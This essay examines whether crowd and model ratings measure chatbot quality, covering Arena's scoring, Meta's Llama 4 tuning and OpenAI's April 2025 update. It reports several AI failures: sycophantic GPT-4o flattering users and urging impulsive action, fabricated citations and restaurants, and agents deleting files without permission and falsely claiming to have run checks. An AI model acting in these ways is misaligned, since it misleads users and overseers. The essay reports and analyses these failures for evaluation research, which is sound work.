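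On endorsing, the model judges agreed with the trained raters' average more closely than the two trained raters agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues caution that this does not make the models better judges than people, because averaging two raters' scores removes some of each rater's quirks. They had also chosen many replies that Qwen rated high on endorsement and many that it rated low, and agreement is usually higher on such a spread than on typical replies.

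Endorsing is not always a mistake, since some people who complain have been treated unfairly. The study did not measure how the replies affected anyone, but it does show that ordinary readers can rate replies favourably and miss a behaviour that a developer may want to control. Missing knowledge is the most likely cause, because many participants did not separate comforting a person from confirming that person's story, even though they had only three replies to read and a guide that told them what to look for.

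### Random errors and shared errors

The lay raters also disagreed with one another. The reliability of a single person's rating of endorsing was 0.08, where 1 means perfect consistency. Errors that differ from rater to rater are noise, and they tend to cancel out when enough people rate the same reply. Averaging does not remove shared bias, which is an error that most raters make in the same direction on the same item. With three raters per reply, the study cannot show how much of the 40% that people missed was noise and how much was shared bias.

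The case for averaging goes back to Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the emotions in 100 news headlines that six experts had already rated. A single expert's ratings correlated better with the other experts' ratings than a single worker's did, averaging 0.58 against 0.42 across six emotions. When the workers' ratings were averaged, it took four workers on average to match one expert. All 7,000 ratings cost $2.

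Two workers were enough to match the expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of the expert's level (0.69 against 0.71).

The workers did well on most of the other tasks too. They judged whether "president" meant a company executive, the US president or another head of state in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the expert label once, and in that case the expert label was wrong. Ten workers reached 90% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, slightly below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts.

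All of these tasks rely on things most adults know. A headline about a nuclear test is not written to seem cheerful. Chatbot answers are different because some wrong ones look better than the right ones.

### How far a majority vote can go

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that raters compare pairs of answers and one answer in each pair is truly better. In 80% of the pairs the better answer also looks better, and each rater picks it 75% of the time. In the other 20% the worse answer looks better, and each rater picks the better one only 35% of the time. A single vote is then right 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 67% of the time.

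For a majority of five, at least three votes must be right. The chance of that, if each vote is right with probability p, is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The majority is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs and 24% of the misleading ones, or 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.24 ≈ 76% of all pairs. The extra votes raised accuracy on the ordinary pairs and lowered it on the misleading ones.

| Votes per pair | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Overall, 20% misleading | Overall, 40% misleading |
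|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 35% | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 90% | 24% | 76% | 63% |
| 19 | 99% | 9% | 81% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

If 20% of pairs are misleading, accuracy peaks at 81% with 19 votes. It then falls towards 80%, because further votes barely improve accuracy on the ordinary pairs and keep lowering it on the misleading ones. No number of these raters matches an expert who is right 85% of the time. If 40% of pairs are misleading, accuracy never goes above 64%, and an unlimited number of votes does barely better than one. The share of misleading pairs may well rise, since training a model to win approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

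The calculation assumes that, on any given pair, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Real raters often come from the same pool, read the same instructions and may find the same misleading web page, so five votes usually help less than five independent votes would, and the 76% is optimistic. The calculation also assumes that a misleading pair is equally likely to fool every rater. If different pairs fool different people, a mixed group of raters can do better than the table suggests.

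### Votes that are not independent

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if every voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. On a misleading pair, each rater is wrong more often than not, so by the same reasoning the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what happens when the independence condition fails, using a panel of nine language models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. Kohli estimated the panel's worth in independent votes as

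k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same individual error rates. On a second dataset, the best single model beat the panel, 84% to 78%. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

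Using different models does not remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that they shared errors even when they differed in model family or prompt style. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors in repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of at least 0.94.

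People do better than models on this measure. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the same 100 people per item supplied both the labels and the answer key, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. The estimate therefore cannot capture the kind of shared bias that caps accuracy in the worked example.

The number of independent votes can also make a group of raters look more accurate than it is. In the worked example with 20% misleading pairs, the correlation between two raters' errors is only 0.12, so by Kohli's formula an unlimited number of such raters would be equivalent to almost nine independent votes. Nine independent raters, each right 67% of the time, would reach 86% accuracy, which is better than the expert. The actual limit is 80%, because the errors cluster on pairs where most raters choose wrongly.

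A developer can estimate noise cheaply by giving the same items to several raters and measuring how often they disagree. Shared bias does not show up as disagreement, so to find it someone has to compare a sample of the votes with an answer key or with the judgments of better-informed raters, as Chi and colleagues did with their 60 replies.

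## What do public chatbot votes measure?

Studies of generalist raters usually recruit a few dozen people. Arena, the public voting site, had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, according to its own count. That many votes cancel out random errors but not errors that voters share, so the meaning of a high score depends on what those voters reward.

Arena started in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

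### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and the site shows the models' names only after that vote. Visitors can also choose which models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count towards the rankings, since people who know the names may favour a brand.

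Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Developers fit reward models with the same rule, but a reward model scores each answer separately, while Arena gives each chatbot a single score. The scale resembles that of chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400)),

where S_A and S_B are the two models' scores. In November 2025 the top thirty models on the general leaderboard spanned about 60 points, according to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*. Dividing 60 by 400 gives 0.15, 10^−0.15 is about 0.71, and 1 / 1.71 is 0.585. So the top model would beat the thirtieth only about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

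Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. To keep the scale steady, LMArena (2025) fixed the score of an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and scored the others relative to it.

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more headings, bullet points and bold text. Arena corrects for this with style control, which adds terms to the scoring formula for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. Fitting the formula estimates how much those features help an answer win, and a model's score reflects whatever they do not explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wins 60% of its battles against a rival, a lead of 70 points. If its longer and more heavily formatted answers account for 40 of those points, style control leaves it a lead of 30, or a 54% chance of winning.

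Style control may take away credit that some longer answers deserve for covering more. It also doesn't detect wrong answers that are short and plainly formatted.

### The original case for crowd votes

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that the fixed question sets in the usual tests can leak into a model's training data, and that questions with a single right answer cover little of what people ask chatbots to do. Arena's users supply new questions every day. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest made up only 1% of the total.

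Chiang and colleagues also tested whether voters agreed with experts. They took 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then the top-ranked model, and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts judged each battle without knowing which model had written which answer, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues took as evidence that the votes were of decent quality.

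These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging, so the raters would often agree by chance. Chiang and colleagues report the win rate each rater gave GPT-4 Turbo, which lets us estimate how often they would agree by chance. The last two columns below assume that nobody declared a tie.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
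|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 74% | 67% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83% | 71% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79% | 76% | 0.16 |

Ties would lower the agreement expected by chance, so the true kappas are probably somewhat higher. Even so, the test provides little evidence about whether voters can judge a close contest, and on the GPT-3.5 battles the two experts agreed with each other hardly more than the voters agreed with them. The voters picked the same overall winner as the experts, but by a smaller margin. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama in 81% of the battles, against 89% and 87% for the experts.

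The experts were Berkeley graduate students, and Chiang and colleagues did not match them to the subjects of the prompts, so they were careful readers rather than specialists. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, as one would expect if the experts' main advantage was the time they spent checking.

### What people ask

Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Yonsei University study of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, found that about 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. Variations on "How many r's are there in 'strawberry'?" appeared 205 times.

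More than 1,000 of the prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, compared with about 73% in the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. These votes make up less than 1% of the total, so they can hardly affect the ranking, and Arena filters out duplicate conversations before it calculates scores. But they suggest that many people vote whether or not they have a reason to.

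The mix of prompts also changes over time. English accounted for 77% of conversations up to January 2024 and slightly more than half of recent ones by July 2025. In 2025 Arena began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two newly chosen models that both carried on from the winning answer. LMArena found that Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. About 30% of votes came from later rounds, so a score partly reflected how well a model continued a conversation that another model had started.

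Arena's general score is an average over whatever its visitors happen to ask. That doesn't make the votes wrong, but a hospital or law firm choosing a model has no particular reason to want that average.

### Expert prompts and expert voters

Arena has tried to separate its more demanding users from the rest. In November 2025 it launched Arena Expert, a leaderboard that counts only votes on expert-level prompts. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, classifies each prompt, without the answers, by whether it shows the reasoning and framing typical of an expert. About 5.5% of prompts pass, including one about a railway accident in which a controller misunderstood the phrase "Clear on Main". A question about getting rid of staghorn algae in an aquarium was classified as hard but not expert.

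LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, published in December 2025, compares 139 models on general and expert prompts, with style control applied. The difference was especially large for two new models:

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 1465 | 1440 |

By the formula above, Grok 4.1 would narrowly beat Opus 4.5 on general prompts, with 50.7% of the votes, but Opus 4.5 would win 65% on expert prompts. The expert scores are less certain because they come from fewer votes. A month earlier, Arena's margins of error on them had reached 36 points for a recent model. Errors of that size would not account for the 105-point gap between the two models on expert prompts.

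Arena describes these as prompts "from expert users", but nobody checks who the users are. The label depends on the prompt, so a student who pastes in a homework question about Kakutani's fixed-point theorem may count as an expert. More importantly, the prompts change along with the voters. Opus 4.5 may be better at difficult questions, in which case Grok 4.1's general score is a fair measure of how well it answers ordinary ones. Or the people who ask difficult questions may notice mistakes that other voters miss, in which case Grok 4.1's general score includes something like an apparent gain.

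Arena's data offer some support for the view that the prompts matter. On expert prompts, models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9. Extra reasoning should help most on hard questions, whoever is voting. But Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning (85 points) than with it (52), so extra reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

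Some evidence also suggests that expert prompts attract better votes. With equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts and 56 on general ones. Careless voting narrows the spread. If a third of voters chose at random, a model that would win 65% of careful votes would win only 60%, and its lead would shrink from about 108 points to 70. But harder prompts would also widen the spread, because weaker models fail on them more often.

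Separating the two explanations would require showing the same answers to both kinds of rater, as Freitag and colleagues did for translations when they gave crowd workers and professionals the same scale. Arena's ordinary procedure doesn't allow this, because the person who asks the question also votes on the answers.

LMArena offers one comparison with professional judgment, using GDPval, an OpenAI test whose tasks and assessments come from people who work in the relevant occupations. For the five models that both included, LMArena's expert leaderboard gave nearly the same order as GDPval. Both put Claude Opus 4.1 first and GPT-4o last, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. By contrast, the chat version of GPT-4o was only 4 points behind GPT-5 in a version of the general leaderboard that gave eight occupational fields equal weight. Five models are too few to prove much, but filtering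 the prompts seems to have moved LMArena's ranking closer to that of the professionals.

### The dispute with Surge AI

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one vote, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz. In another, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

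Without ties, coin flips would have disagreed with Surge about as often, so taken literally, the figure means that the votes contained no information about which answer Surge considered better. That is hard to believe, because the public votes ranked GPT-4 Turbo far ahead of Llama 2 13B. Surge does not explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. The sample may have consisted mostly of close contests, or Surge may have counted every tie as a disagreement. Surge also claims that voters decide in about two seconds, but gives no timing data.

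The examples are more convincing than the percentage, and they don't involve specialist knowledge. Anyone can multiply 9 by 13, but these voters apparently didn't check the answer.

Surge has since launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, whose raters judge answers in their own fields. They use questions from their own past, often ones whose outcome they already know, and Surge reports that they can spend hours on a single response. One model answered a question about dopamine receptors with a citation after every claim. The links led to real pages on PubMed, a database of medical research, but raters trained in pharmacology and neuroscience found that the papers were unrelated to the claims. Another rater, who lived near Latham, New York, noticed that most of the restaurants a model recommended did not exist.

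Antidote differs from Arena in its prompts, its raters and the time spent per answer, so any of these could explain a difference between their rankings. Surge's announcement gives examples but doesn't report the number of raters or how often they agreed. Raters who remember how a problem turned out have an advantage that most experts lack, so Antidote probably sets a higher standard than expert review alone.

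Both companies have a financial stake in whether AI developers trust free votes. Surge sells developers expert labels and would benefit if they stopped trusting the votes, while Arena would lose because it sells evaluations built on its users' votes. An outside group could settle much of the argument by having reviewers check a few hundred randomly chosen votes, then publishing who the reviewers were and how often they agreed with each other.

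*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft by a University of Toronto economist, supports a milder view than Surge's. It found that the quality Arena's voters perceive is strongly associated with models' benchmark results. Arena's votes seem to reflect skill but also, to a sizeable degree, presentation.

### Checking the facts behind the votes

The most detailed evidence about accuracy comes from Arena itself, which in July 2026 published an audit of more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. A program split each answer into claims and kept those that a web search could settle. Language models with web access then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won a "factuality battle", and the Bradley-Terry formula turned those results into scores, as it does with votes.

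About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive relationship with their scores from votes, and most of the models that voters liked best did worse as Arena gave more weight to factuality. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 dropped sharply. OpenAI's models tended to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed flat.

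Some of that decline is to be expected, because models at the top of any ranking tend to fall when it is combined with a second measure that has little to do with the first. The audit also favours caution, since an answer that makes no claims can never lose on factuality, while a long and useful answer with one error can. But the votes would have matched the audit much more closely if voters had wanted accuracy above all, so the weak relationship does show that the votes are a poor guide to which model makes fewer false statements.

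Arena concedes this, and its new combined ranking gives factuality a weight of 25%. But the combined ranking is optional, and the leaderboard doesn't show it by default. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the fact-checking is more pedantic than an average person would be, and only someone facing very high stakes would want to rank models by factuality alone.

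The audit relied on language models to check claims, although Arena adjusted their probabilities to fit a set of verified examples. It also does not cover claims that no web page can settle, such as whether a piece of advice suits a particular patient.

### One ranking for people who want different things

Even if every voter were careful and well informed, a single ranking could mislead, because people want different things from a chatbot. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, illustrates this with six imaginary models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the votes in any battle, so the leaderboard runs from a to f. A user who tries the top three gets a, b and c, the three that 40% of the population likes least.

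A second constructed population has ten equal groups, each with its own order of preference. The vote shares in every pairing are exactly the same as before, and so is the leaderboard. But this time everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and the top three serve the whole population well, a difference that can't be seen in the pairwise totals.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to avoid this. If a leaderboard lists its top k models, no more than about 1/k of users should prefer the same unlisted model to all of them. The first population breaks this rule for a top three, because 40% prefer f to all three and the limit is about a third. In simulations built partly from Arena's data, the current method could break the rule, while their alternative did much better. However, they prove only that their method keeps the share below roughly 16/k, which rules out nothing for a list of sixteen models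 or fewer. Their method also needs each user to compare several pairs of models.

Caoui found large differences in taste among Arena's voters, mainly over style (readability, length, tone and formatting). If that is right, a single ranking does less harm to people who care mostly about whether answers are correct. The finding also shows a weakness in style control, which applies the same average correction to voters who like long answers and to those who dislike them.

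A user's profession seems to influence which models they prefer, as well as the topic of the question. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in more than 100,000 battles on a rival site run by Scale, a company that also sells labels. The study took professions from users' résumés, so it had more information about its voters than Arena has.

Arena now publishes separate rankings for several occupational fields. In November 2025, Claude models led in software and mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led in writing and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine and healthcare. But Arena sorts prompts by subject, so the votes on medical answers come mostly from people who happened to ask a medical question. Laypeople are poor at telling accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones, so GPT-4o's medical score is weak evidence that a doctor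 would approve of its advice.

Jung and colleagues suggest letting users set the weights themselves. They built an interface in which a person picks the kinds of prompt that matter to them and watches the ranking change. They tried it with only ten people, but the idea addresses the problem of somebody else's mix of questions determining the order, though it doesn't improve the quality of the votes.

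### Arena in late 2026

According to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In June its annualized revenue was $100 million, up from $30 million in January. Its customers include the companies whose models it ranks. They can test unreleased versions on the site under code names, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises. In 2025, Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for Arena.

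Human votes still produce the main ranking, but Arena has been adding measures that do not depend on them. Since July 2026 it has shown automatic scores for new models while votes accumulate. In October it introduced an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions in which 27 models carried out tasks for users. The index counts failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. A voter comparing two chat answers reads only the final messages, so they could not notice either failure.

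## What happens when developers tune models to win users' votes?

A high Arena ranking is good publicity, so AI companies have a reason to aim for one directly. They can find out what voters like and train a model to provide it, or enter several versions and publish only the best score. Meta appears to have done both before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. That same month, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and withdrew it within days.

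### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, but that score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. The experimental version ranked second, and fifth with style control switched on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

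Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently on Arena than on other services, even with the standing instructions that Meta recommended. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that the services hosting the model needed a few days to set it up correctly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Neither point explained the gap, because Meta had entered a different model on Arena.

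Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions and had optimised the one on Arena for chat. Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta had not told visitors that the score did not apply to the free download.

On 8 April, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to test the downloadable version and said it would update its policies. In those battles, the experimental Maverick consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. By 12 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

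Ranks exaggerate such differences because many models have nearly the same score. Still, style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, while the version without the special tuning ranked thirty places lower. Style control would not adjust for the appeal of emoticons or a chattier tone, and the experimental version may also have given better answers. We cannot tell from votes alone how much each contributed to its lead.

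The downloadable Maverick did reasonably well on tests with known answers. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking when the model was released. But it did poorly on a test of understanding long stories, scoring 28.1% with texts of 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder summarises the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also says he has had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

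### How many versions did Meta test?

The experimental Maverick was one of many Meta models on the site that spring. Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, using a script to ask the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them.

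The researchers found 27 unreleased models from Meta this way, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They could not see these models' scores, because Arena publishes results only for models that become publicly available.

The count of 27 is approximate. Seven of the models gave only one to four usable answers each, and a model that another company built from Llama might also call itself Llama. The script may also have missed some models, since it could only find those it happened to encounter.

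Arena disputes that this was favouritism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that Arena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. By Arena's count, it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues used Cohere's models and data for their experiments, and Cohere competes with the companies they criticise.

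### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company enters one model, which collects 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Its score is the model's true standing with voters plus an error that depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. Singh and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of that error, its typical size, as 347/√n points for n votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, so on average the score is right.

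Suppose the company enters two identical copies and publishes the higher score. That score is too low only if both copies score too low by chance, which happens a quarter of the time. On average it is 3.6 points too high. With ten identical copies the average excess is about 10 points, and with fifty it is about 14. The model is the same in every case, but each extra copy gives the company another chance at a lucky score.

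This excess is called selection bias. It shrinks as new voters judge the published model, because the earlier luck doesn't affect their choices. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the 14-point excess falls to about 7 points after another 3,000 votes, and to less than 2 after another 27,000.

The main dispute was over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of model variants with an average score of 1200 and found that the best of 20 would score about 50 points above the average. Their summary instead gives about 100 points from only 10 variants, which seems to be left over from an earlier version of the simulation.

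Arena answered that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would fall to zero as fresh votes arrived. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the original simulation only drew random scores from a bell curve. A wider curve gives a higher best score, and the researchers had chosen the width. The current version of the paper simulates individual battles, which answers part of the objection, but the researchers still had to assume how much the variants differ in quality.

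Arena's 11 points and the simulated 50 rest on different assumptions. Arena assumed that all the variants were identical, so only luck could separate their scores, while Singh and colleagues assumed that some variants were truly better liked than others, as variants with different training would be. For identical variants, the formula from Singh and colleagues gives at most 17.7 points with 50 tests, and the exact calculation gives the 14 points above. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the effect of luck.

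The next table separates luck from real differences among 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, assuming that the variants' true scores follow a bell curve. Singh and colleagues use a spread of 20 points as an example, but nobody outside the companies knows the real figure.

| Typical true difference from the average variant | Winner's expected lead over the average | Part due to luck | Part that voters really prefer |
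|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | 14 | 0 |
| 10 points | 27 points | 8 | 19 |
| 20 points | 47 points | 4 | 43 |

The more the variants truly differ, the less luck matters, because the winner is usually the one voters actually prefer. Fresh votes would remove the effect shown in the third column but not the one in the fourth.

### The test with identical models

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

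Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the result showed only ordinary statistical noise. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. But the researchers were trying to show that noise can help a company that can choose among its scores. The test is too small to measure how much it helps, though it does show that noise alone can move a model several places.

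They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only a few per cent of the time, so voters probably liked one version better. In Cohere's internal tests, each version had been slightly better on different benchmarks, so the vote could easily have decided which one to release.

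Luck is unlikely to explain Maverick's fall of thirty places. Even the closely packed top thirty of November 2025 had scores spanning several times the bias that 50 identical variants would produce.

### What fresh votes do not remove

Arena sees no harm in the part of the gain that comes from real differences between models. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Likewise, Arena criticized Meta for poor disclosure but not for the tuning itself.

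Arena has a point when the company releases the version that won, because people then get a chatbot they like better. But the argument assumes that the best-liked model is the best model, and Arena's own later audit found only a weak relationship between a model's votes and the accuracy of its claims. If a developer's variants differ mainly in tone, choosing among them by votes selects for tone. More votes would have made the experimental Maverick's score of 1417 more precise, but there is no reason to expect that they would have lowered it much.

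Companies can also train models on the questions Arena's visitors ask. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question the model receives. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

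Those questions help a developer prepare for later ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Most questions were new, but their general mix probably changes slowly enough for one month's sample to be a good guide to the next month's.

To estimate what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. They also tested the models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam questions that had exposed the shortcomings of the ChatGPT copies.

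| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while accuracy on the exam questions did not improve.

Arena rejected the 112% figure as evidence about its leaderboard because a language model, not human voters, judges ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues had already cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's, which is in effect a reply to that objection. But the correlation comes from comparing many different models, most of which had not been tuned for the test, so it is weaker evidence that a model tuned on Arena data would gain as much with real voters.

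Some of the gain may also be real skill at answering open questions, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. Still, the pattern resembles what Gudibande and colleagues found when they trained models on shared ChatGPT conversations, where preference scores rose but knowledge did not improve. Together, the results suggest that a model trained on Arena data mostly learns how to answer the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask, and gains little knowledge.

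Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every variant a company tests, and to limit the number of variants. Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The new votes would help correct a score inflated by luck, but a model tuned to voters' taste would still keep its high score. Publishing every variant's score would not correct for this tuning either, though it would show how much a company can change its score by tuning one model differently.

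### The GPT-4o update

Meta's tuned model stayed on Arena, where a few thousand people voted on it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out its tuned model to everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains the cause in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each signal has a weight, and the model learns to produce answers with a high combined score. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations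 and included fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI presented this as a likely explanation and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time.

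Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users scores them 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on the users' signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Shifting 20% of the weight to users' approval still leaves the candid answer scoring well above the flattering one. After a second shift of the same size, the flattering answer scores higher, and training then makes flattery more likely.

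### Why the review did not stop it

Before launch, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

The A/B test could hardly have given an independent warning, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had supplied the new training signal. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2019, when they advised against evaluating a model with the people who trained it. Users also see only their own conversations, so someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant cannot see the model praising everyone else's.

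The remaining check was hands-on testing by OpenAI's own specialists, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

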